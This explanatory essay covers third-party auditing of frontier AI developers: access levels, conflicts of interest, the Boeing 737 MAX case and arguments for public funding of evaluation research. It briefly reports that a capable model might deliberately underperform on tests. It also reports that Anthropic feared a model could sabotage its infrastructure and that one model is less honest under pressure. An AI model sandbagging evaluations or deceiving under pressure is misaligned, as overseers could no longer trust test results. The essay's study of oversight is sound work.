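# Independent AI safety research and third-party audits: funding, access and the checking of AI developers

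## Who checks AI developers, and what the words mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a developer is a company that trains one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best known. Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, decide whether the results are good enough, and publish a report of the findings. This is usually called self-assessment.

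Independent AI safety research and third-party auditing would add an outside check on AI developers. In the fullest version of the idea, governments and charities fund researchers who work independently of developers, developers give those researchers access to their models, and professional evaluators and auditors examine the companies' safety claims. Parts of this already exist, mostly on a voluntary basis. People use "tested" and "audited" loosely for all of it, so this section starts with what happens to a model before its public release.

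### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was ready for Anthropic's own staff in February 2026. Anthropic first trained it on web text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. A second stage, called post-training, turned the result into an assistant. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and the developer saves copies of them along the way. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot". Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are technical measures or procedures meant to stop a model causing harm. Testers want that version because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them.

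Early signs in training worried Anthropic. Its system card, published that April, describes a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first of the kind, held before staff could use an early version of the model widely. Alignment here means whether a model acts as its makers intend, and Anthropic specifically feared that this one might damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed and went into internal use on 24 February. Testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it for risks related to cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

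Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and colleagues criticise them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risk, then decides how the new model affects the overall risk assessment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It still kept the model off general sale, largely because of its hacking ability, and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic notes in the card that its policy did not require the restriction.

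Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk regardless. This procedure formally applies only to the Risk Reports that Anthropic issues every three to six months on all its models together, but the company generally follows the same internal steps when a new model changes its assessment of the risks. Outside reviewers may comment but have no vote.

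By June, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a safeguard automatically sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to fulfil them. Some legitimate scientific and security work goes to the weaker model too. Anthropic's September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so anyone reading a test result needs to know which of the two the testers used.

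In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capability, the top level on the company's own scale. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security around the model's checkpoints, added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and paused work that did not comply. Shortly before launch, OpenAI said that advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a group of testers. General release followed on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

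Developers release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and also engaged outside evaluators, whose input contributes to the launch decision. System cards include unfavorable findings as well as favorable ones. Anthropic disclosed that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, and that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

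In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model on its own scale as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for the ability to improve AI. OpenAI published a shorter *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. Nineteen days later, it revised some health scores in the card after finding a misconfiguration in the original tests. Readers can learn a good deal from these documents, but OpenAI wrote the scale, judged the results against it and chose what to publish.

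### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

The terms used in AI auditing are not yet standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable set of definitions. The paper argues at length for outside audits, and several of its authors are employed by organisations that test models, but readers can use the definitions without accepting the argument.

An example from company accounts makes the terms easier to tell apart. Suppose a chain of shops publishes its figures for the year. Someone who counts the stock in the warehouse is doing an evaluation, which is any activity that measures or analyses something. Someone who asks the bank whether the £3 million in the accounts is really there is doing verification, which means confirming that one specific claim is true. Assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is the whole process in which a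 qualified person works systematically through the company's records, systems and statements, then tells readers whether the accounts are accurate or the rules have been followed.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI developer's system card is comparable to a company's financial accounts. The developer's safeguards and security measures correspond to internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Testing how well a model can plan a cyberattack is an example of evaluation, while confirming that outsiders tested the same version that is on sale is an example of verification. An audit of a developer would combine evaluation and verification, draw on confidential material, and include an assurance level, meaning how much confidence the audit gives and what the reader must still take on trust.

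Accountants have long-established rules about what a set of accounts must contain, but system cards have no comparable standard, so an AI auditor has less to check them against. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. The accounting profession calls this the "expectations gap", and AI auditors would probably face it too.

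By these definitions, most outside work on frontier models is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found little verification as of January 2026, partly because developers' claims were often too vague to confirm or refute. In their view, frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist. However, they counted a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

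### Insiders, rivals and third parties

A developer's own team knows the model best and has far more computing power and access than anyone else, but it works for the company that wants to sell the model.

A business partner or rival is further removed from the developer but still has its own interests. A customer who tests a model before buying it wants to know whether it suits the customer's purposes, which may have little to do with public safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. This has technical merit, since few people know better where such systems go wrong. But the two companies compete, and each knew that the other was testing its models. Those incentives could make a tester harsher or more lenient, and a reader can't easily tell which.

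A third party, in the strict sense, has no stake in the result. Anthropic defines what this means for the organisations it picks to review its Risk Reports. The organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also excludes teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers. Organisations meet this standard to varying degrees.

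An outsider named in a system card may not have checked anything. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes several jobs that the Forum's members give to outside experts. Some experts confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Others apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Others supply knowledge the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the company then uses internally. This help is valuable, but it is closer to consultancy than to a check. The Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes and that few organisations can yet do them well. Independent writers mostly agree with the second claim, but the first should be read with the knowledge that the Forum's members are the companies under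 examination.

### Who the outsiders are

Academics and small nonprofits are the loosest group. They study models after release, publish what they find, and sometimes grade the safety policies that companies post online. They depend on grants and usually have the same access as any paying customer. Some of their security tests break developers' terms of use, so they also depend on developers tolerating those tests.

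Specialist evaluators concentrate on particular dangers or methods. METR studies how well models work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio covers biological risk, and Transluce focuses on models' internals. They sometimes test a model before release, but only if the developer invites them. Their money comes from charity, developers, or both. They are small, with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo, according to Brundage and colleagues.

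Government testing institutes are state bodies that examine frontier models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. Both depend on public budgets, and on developers' cooperation where no law compels them to hand over unreleased models.

AI developers are already familiar with security auditors, who use established standards such as ISO 27001 to check whether a company protects its data and systems. Auditing for dangers specific to AI is far less developed. An auditing firm earns its income from fees, normally paid by the company it examines, and needs an agreed standard to audit against.

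Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and state institutes together probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI at the start of 2026, not counting ordinary security auditors.

### How far an outsider can see into a model

A tester with black-box access can give a model questions or tasks and read its responses, as an ordinary user does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers), the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or some of its internal activity. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's weights, design and internal activity as it runs. Each level includes the ones before it, so the tester can find out more at each level.

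Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for things that surround the model: training data, internal documents, logs, the helpful-only version, and permission to train the model further. In January 2026 most outside testers had only black-box access. Developers guard the weights most closely because anyone who copies them has the model, which is why OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights.

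### Money, access and freedom to publish

To do this work, outsiders of any kind need money, access and freedom to publish. Money pays for staff and computing, and outside testers generally have a fraction of what a developer's own safety team can spend.

Funding does not guarantee access, though. The UK institute is well funded by the standards of this field, and it tested Astra before release on the narrow question of how far people could monitor the model's reasoning. It completed four evaluations but could not complete the ones in which the model acts over many steps. In the card, OpenAI reports the institute's caution that a lack of testing time limited the depth of its analysis.

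Freedom to publish is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and these often restrict what the evaluator may disclose. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside testing of its models without naming the testers. Brundage and colleagues report that in such cases an outsider typically cannot tell whether the testers are allowed to discuss their work.

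## Why developers' own safety tests are thought not to be enough

People who want outside checks on AI developers make four separate complaints about self-assessment. The company that profits from a release also judges whether the release is safe. Its staff may overlook dangers that an outsider would notice. Nobody outside the company can confirm what it publishes. Finally, a careless company can publish the same assurances as a careful one.

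### The company that profits also decides

Developers decide when their own models are too dangerous to sell, while competing with each other on ability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that models launch on time, but offer little evidence of how often this happens.

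The conflict of interest clearly doesn't determine every decision. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the worst cybersecurity rating on its own scale. Developers also have selfish reasons to avoid disasters, since a bad enough accident could ruin them. But both companies were applying rules that they had written and could rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and it needed no approval from a regulator or auditor to do so. Researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They warmed to the new policy on a closer reading, partly because it introduced regular Risk Reports.

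### A release decision in numbers

Even an honest developer can have a conflict of interest, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose that releasing a model would bring a developer $300 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer would bear only a tenth of any harm, perhaps because it could not pay more or because many victims could not prove the cause. Its expected share of the harm is then $100 million, which is less than the $300 million it would gain from the release.

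The release is worth $300 million minus $100 million to the developer, a gain of $200 million. For society it is worth $300 million minus $1 billion, a loss of $700 million. (This counts the developer's income as the only benefit. If customers gained more than $700 million beyond what they paid, release would be the right choice for society too.)

If a $150 million safeguard cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%, expected harm would fall to $100 million, of which the developer would bear $10 million.

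| Choice | Value to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model as it is | +$200 million | −$700 million |
| Add the safeguard, then release | +$140 million | +$50 million |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 |

The developer does best by skipping the safeguard, even if it knows every number in the table and is honest about them. Without the safeguard, it profits from release whenever the chance of disaster is below 3%, but society benefits only when that chance is below 0.3%. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe well enough to say where in that range a real model falls. A company under commercial pressure can therefore settle in good faith on an estimate that favors release.

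An outside evaluator might conclude that the true chance is 4%. The developer's expected share of the harm would then be $400 million, and it would hold back out of self-interest. But if the evaluator confirms the 1%, the developer has no new reason to stop, and the report makes a difference only if somebody else acts on it. A government might require the safeguard, or customers might leave, and once the developer had lost more than $200 million in sales it would no longer gain from release. An evaluation alone would not raise the developer's share of the harm above a tenth, because that share depends on liability law and insurance.

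This is why the power to stop a release matters so much in current proposals. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals from mid-2026. A draft bill in Congress would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene, Anthropic wanted government to be able to block or deter a dangerous release, and OpenAI proposed only an advisory role for government. The comparison deserves some caution because Fathom has spent two years developing the approach the draft bill adopts, in which the government licenses private verifiers.

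### What insiders may miss

A developer with no conflict of interest could still misjudge the safety of its own system. People in close-knit teams can keep their doubts to themselves and help each other explain away warnings, which psychologists call "groupthink". Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can counter this and bring expertise that the developer lacks. An auditor who works with several companies can also compare them and pass on what works. Government testers have found problems before release that developers then fixed, which is some evidence that outside testing adds to developers' own.

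This is an argument for a second opinion, which need not come from outside the developer. At Anthropic, colleagues already criticise specialists' findings. Having a different employer helps outsiders speak freely, but they can still share the insiders' blind spots because the field is small and people move around in it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage, the lead author of the case for audits, spent seven years at OpenAI, and that developers often lure away the few people qualified to audit them.

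### Claims that outsiders cannot verify

Brundage told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". He compared their models with a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire safety. Someone who buys access to an AI model mostly has to rely on what the developer says about its own tests.

Brundage and colleagues note that readers of a developer's published results often can't tell under exactly what conditions the developer ran a test, whether the result holds in ordinary use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. They expect the problem to get worse. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them as customers. Developers already withhold some details about biological and chemical threats, with good reason, since criminals could use them. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately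 do badly on a test, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

This complaint is the hardest of the four to dispute because it applies even to honest and competent developers, who cannot prove on their own that they have those qualities. Such a developer may therefore want an audit for its own benefit, particularly if its customers include hospitals or governments.

### When careful and careless companies can say the same thing

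In some markets where buyers can't judge quality, sellers of good products bear higher costs but get no higher price, so they gradually give up. Economists call this "adverse selection", and Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI is prone to it. In the example above, a careful developer pays for the safeguard and makes $140 million, while a careless rival skips it and makes $200 million. Both announce that their models are safe. An audit that exposed the difference would make caution more profitable if it brought the careful developer extra business worth more than $60 million plus the cost of the audit.

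Something like this works for household goods, where companies pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, to certify their products because many buyers avoid uncertified ones. But people who buy a toaster want to keep their own homes safe. A business choosing an AI model will similarly care about leaked data and wrong answers, and may pay for evidence on both, but it has much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. Better information would help the market reward reliability, but I would not expect it to do nearly as much to reduce catastrophic risk.

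Voluntary audits can put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they bear the cost while their rivals opt out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and that product testing has often reached every company only when the law required it. Insurers might add some pressure by offering better terms to audited companies, although some insurers currently do not cover harm from AI at all.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

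The Boeing 737 MAX is a common example of what can go wrong when a company certifies its own work. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots were largely unaware that it existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs in the United States, but it delegates much of the checking. At Boeing it relied on "authorized representatives", who act on the FAA's behalf but are paid and supervised by Boeing. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated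 79 of 91. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives.

Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded felt "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Before that survey, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's representatives knew about the test. The committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

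Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, supported it on the main issue. Its auditors concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means that the process could allow a dangerous aircraft to be approved.

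The Boeing case also complicates the argument for outside checks, because the FAA was one. House staff documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Whistleblowers also told the committee that Boeing engineers with the relevant expertise had given warnings and that nobody had listened, so groupthink doesn't fully explain what went wrong.

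Delegation also has a better record than the MAX alone would suggest. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. In September 2025 the FAA began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing the certificates that individual planes need before they can fly. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings over eight months, and it handed the job back to Boeing while continuing its own inspections. But checking that a new plane matches an approved design is easier than judging the design. The FAA (2026) approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, that August, after a review that took almost a decade and in which it performed or directly reviewed significant safety-critical work.

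The Boeing case differs from AI in several ways. Boeing's representatives applied a regulator's detailed standards, whereas AI developers largely choose their own, so in that respect AI has less oversight. Engineers wrote MCAS for a known purpose and could trace its failure to one sensor. Nobody can yet trace a frontier model's behaviour so completely, and an outsider with every document might still not know what the model will do. Aviation regulators can also use decades of accident statistics to tell whether delegation is working, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. And Boeing's concealment is not evidence about the conduct of any AI developer. The lesson for AI is therefore fairly narrow. An outside check needs enough staff, direct access to bad news, and managers who will back its experts.

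### The case for self-assessment

A developer can test a model while it is still in training, compare one checkpoint with the next, and change the training if something looks wrong. An outsider who arrives in the last few weeks can do little more than recommend a delay. An outsider would also struggle to match the speed of Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute could not finish all its tests of Astra.

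Insiders also know how to get a model to perform at its best. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations, as summarised by Fathom, stresses that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget that a tester gives it. An outsider who sets these up badly may declare a dangerous model harmless. Every outsider with privileged access is also another target for thieves, especially if that access includes versions with reduced safeguards.

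The developer decides on a model's release and is the only one that can repair it, so it makes sense to hold the developer accountable for the result. An outside audit could blur that responsibility. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court, but the same audit might help a careless company shift the blame.

European product rules probably offer the best precedent for self-assessment. Manufacturers of many goods may declare their own products safe, but they must test them against agreed standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility for any harm. Regulators make spot checks and can order recalls. For high-risk products, an accredited outsider must also review the design and run tests. Frontier AI has no comparable agreed standards, and even if it did, its catastrophic risks would seem to put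 it in the high-risk group.

### Adding a check, and why publication falls short

Few people therefore propose ending developers' own tests. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing "complements internal safety practices", and the Frontier Model Forum says much the same of outside assessments. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) states that "self-assessment is not enough" but would still require developers to run their own tests. At least one qualified evaluator would then examine the models and publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic admits that a mature field of such evaluators does not yet exist, which is another reason to keep the developers' tests.

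People who agree that outside evaluation should "complement" developers' own tests still disagree about how much of the work outsiders should do. An evaluator who only reviews a company's reasoning depends on the company having asked the right questions. Fathom wants verifiers to test the models directly, using their own tools and methods. That costs more and requires deeper access, but only this approach can catch a danger the developer never looked for.

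Anthropic has backed transparency laws but considers transparency alone insufficient. Requiring developers to publish more would be a cheaper remedy, but some information, such as how to get round a safeguard, should stay secret, and few readers could interpret the rest. Publishing more would also not show that the information was true. GovAI's researchers welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

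Anthropic's standard for such reports is that a member of the public should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. That is a good standard, but only someone who has seen the confidential version can tell whether a report meets it.

Auditors also need developers to publish claims that can be checked. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could easily confirm this without giving readers any useful information.

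## Why governments and charities are asked to fund independent researchers

Before anyone can check an AI developer's claims, somebody has to invent the tests and train the people who run them. Developers, their customers and their insurers all have some reason to pay for this work. The case for government and charitable funding is that these groups together will still pay too little, and that developers will mostly fund research that suits them.

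Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for everyone else and the provider can't easily keep anyone out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Safety knowledge has much in common with these. Once a researcher publishes a way to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, every developer, regulator and customer can use it, including those who paid nothing.

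### A test worth $8 million that nobody builds

In a hypothetical case, a set of tests for one danger costs $3 million to build and would be worth $1 million to each of eight organisations, some of them developers and some government bodies. The tests are worth $8 million in all, so building them would leave the group $5 million better off. But an organisation that built them alone would spend $3 million to gain $1 million.

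If all eight split the bill, each would pay $375,000 and come out $625,000 ahead. An organisation that refused to pay would do better, because it would get the $1 million benefit for free once the others had published the tests. This is called free-riding. If five of the eight refused, the other three would each pay $1 million and only break even, so they would have no reason to go ahead. A government can solve the problem with taxes, which nobody can opt out of, and a charity can solve it because it doesn't need to get its money back.

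The tests could also be built without money from governments or charities. A large developer that valued them at $4 million would build them alone, and everyone else would benefit. Or a company could keep the tests private and charge each organisation $500,000 to use them. But in that case outsiders couldn't inspect the tests, and a company that depended on developers' business would have a reason not to upset them.

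*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. Society does best when investment in tests maximises V − C, where V is the tests' value to everyone and C is their cost. A private builder captures only a fraction of that value, α, so it maximises αV − C and invests too little whenever α is below one. In the example α is one-eighth, so the builder would stop improving the tests when another dollar of spending would still bring society eight dollars of value. Esposito and Zhang do not measure α, so their model does not show how large the shortfall is.

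Competition may push some companies to invest more in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one company provides a language model and several rivals build products on it. The rivals generally invested more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The provider, which is in the same position as a frontier developer, could still invest too little because it was not fully paid for the benefits of its safety work.

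### Tests wear out

Esposito and Zhang argue that a test question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. A question no longer distinguishes between models once they all answer it correctly or its answer has leaked into training data. Models beat human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its release. If the $3 million tests stopped being useful that quickly, replacing them would cost $2 million a year, and probably more over time, because harder questions require experts who are harder to find.

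Publishing a test lets everyone use it, but it also lets developers train their models on it, which complicates the public-good argument. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the current questions secret, publishing the rules for writing and retiring them, and paying for the work with sustained public or "quasi-public" money. Everyone could then use the results, though few people could use the test itself.

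### Who chooses the questions

Funders influence which questions researchers ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose views and methods already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and become the authorities in their field. The process doesn't require anyone to fake a result. A company can also fund sound research on other causes of a harm linked to its products, as Coca-Cola did with studies linking obesity to inactivity.

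Most of the evidence from technology research is about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports industry ties in 49% of the published work it covers. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would fit an effort to shift attention from products to users, but the study could not establish that company money caused it.

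*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None were about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. The researchers expected that topic and two others to progress slowly without help from governments, charities or universities. The count is more than two years old and excludes research the companies did not publish.

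A larger survey suggests that changing the funder would not be enough. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as bad medical advice, persuasion and misinformation. This may be partly because developers hold nearly all the data on how people use their models, and a grant does not give researchers access to it.

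### Salaries, computers and trained people

Technology companies' research budgets "dwarf those of even the best-funded academic labs", as Bak-Coleman and colleagues put it, so universities can't match the salaries or computing power that developers offer. In the survey by Strauss and colleagues, the universities produced more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but received about a third fewer citations.

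Evaluators and audit firms need people to hire, and a law requiring audits would not immediately add to the few hundred specialists who work outside developers. Esposito and Zhang point out that experts who can write the hardest test questions need years of professional practice, which money alone cannot shorten. Somebody would have to fund training posts well before any audit system started.

Some advocates think that total spending on safety should be far higher. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about a paper by the economist Charles Jones, puts the shortfall at more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 1,000. American policymakers value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth roughly $100,000 per person. But nobody knows how much of that risk a given amount of research would remove. The calculation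 also gives no reason to fund outsiders rather than developers' own safety teams.

### Government, charitable and developer money

Each kind of money has typical strengths and weaknesses, though individual funders vary a good deal.

| | Government | Charity | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually slow | Often weeks | Fast when the work suits the company |
| Size | Potentially the largest | Large, but from few donors | Large in-house, often small for outsiders |
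| Stability | Good between changes of policy | Depends on donors' wealth and interests | The company can stop at any time |
| Political exposure | High | Lower, but growing | Varies with the company's standing |
| Freedom to criticise developers | Good | Good, unless donors have stakes in them | Poor |

Charities can move quickly. In its autumn 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation says the first application should take under an hour and promises a final decision within eight weeks. But the foundation had already chosen the subject, which is how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

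Charitable money is also less dependable than it looks. Koivula and Tlaie call it "unpredictable and insufficient" (*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). Stan notes that much of the expected new money will come from people who own shares in AI companies (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). The budget for scrutinising those companies would then rise and fall with their market value. Chen asks what an 80% fall in that value would do to safety funding (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). One commenter replied that the fall might not matter much, because money would be "worth much less in that world". That is plausible if the fall meant AI progress had stalled, but share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps improving.

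Developers sometimes support outside researchers by offering their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service and lists topics the company finds promising, though applicants may propose others. The credits can't pay a researcher's salary, but they are useful to someone who already has one.

Government funding makes researchers independent of AI developers but not of government. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess frontier models, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work and the centres do not rely on developers' money. Liu also criticises a 2026 executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for especially capable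 models and decide which models meet it, leaving outside experts no chance to catch a mistake.

### Should developers pay instead?

Developers create the risk and have plenty of money, so taxpayers may wonder why they should pay for independent research. Blomquist and colleagues, who sympathize with the public-good argument, warn that shared responsibility for safety must not make leading developers less accountable.

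Koivula and Tlaie want each leading developer to put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, each company would have paid between $10 million and $50 million. The plan is meant for assessments of developers' models, but a similar fund could support general research, as long as the companies did not pick the projects.

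A voluntary fund would have the same free-riding problem as the eight organisations. Compulsory payment would solve that, but only a government can require it, and the contribution would then be a tax on developers. The objection is therefore about who should pay, and is compatible with letting somebody other than developers choose the research.

### Could the research speed up AI?

Training with human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more useful. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear line separates safety research from capabilities research, so a charity could end up subsidising a developer's next product.

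Funders can reduce this risk by choosing topics that companies neglect because they have little commercial value. Grants on these topics are also the least likely to duplicate work that companies would have done anyway. But the risk remains for some of the most useful work, because a careless developer can use a good test of a dangerous ability as a training target.

### Can outsiders do the work?

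Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) disagreed about where good research comes from. Several doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research. Another said people in AI safety think "a lot of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia", and attributed this view partly to prejudice.

Whether universities are well placed to do this research probably depends on the subject. Delaney and colleagues think they may be well suited to studying how models work internally, because this does not require the largest models. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and whether others can reproduce it. Checking developers' claims requires the same skills.

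A related worry is that too few people and organisations could use more money well. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert evaluators can't replace a hundred highly expert ones. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, appeals for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which suggests that it has more problems to solve than organisations to fund. Newcomers do seem interested. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes months of applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, the shortage may be of senior people to supervise beginners, which money can help with, though slowly.

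### Political control and donors' priorities

A government can steer grants towards its own priorities or cancel them after an election, and the politicians in charge seldom understand the research. Charitable funding can also draw researchers into politics. Much of it comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom".

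The advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online compares AI evaluators to a "censorship industry" in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It complains that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the federal government. The summary of its case relies on people's past jobs, opinions and connections, and does not identify a mistaken evaluation.

A more serious argument, from *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and some former employees have sold theirs, but Bak-Coleman argues that the structure is the problem, whatever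 any individual intends. The essay documents ties but no biased findings. However, METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in its work, and some outsiders clearly would.

Donors who care most about catastrophe may also neglect more ordinary harms. Other charities can fund some of the research into those harms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, for example, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, which called for more research on AI in everyday use.

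Researchers with several unrelated funders can risk offending one of them. But Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. If so, a researcher could have grants from several charities and still depend on the financial success of two developers.

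## Where the money for independent research comes from

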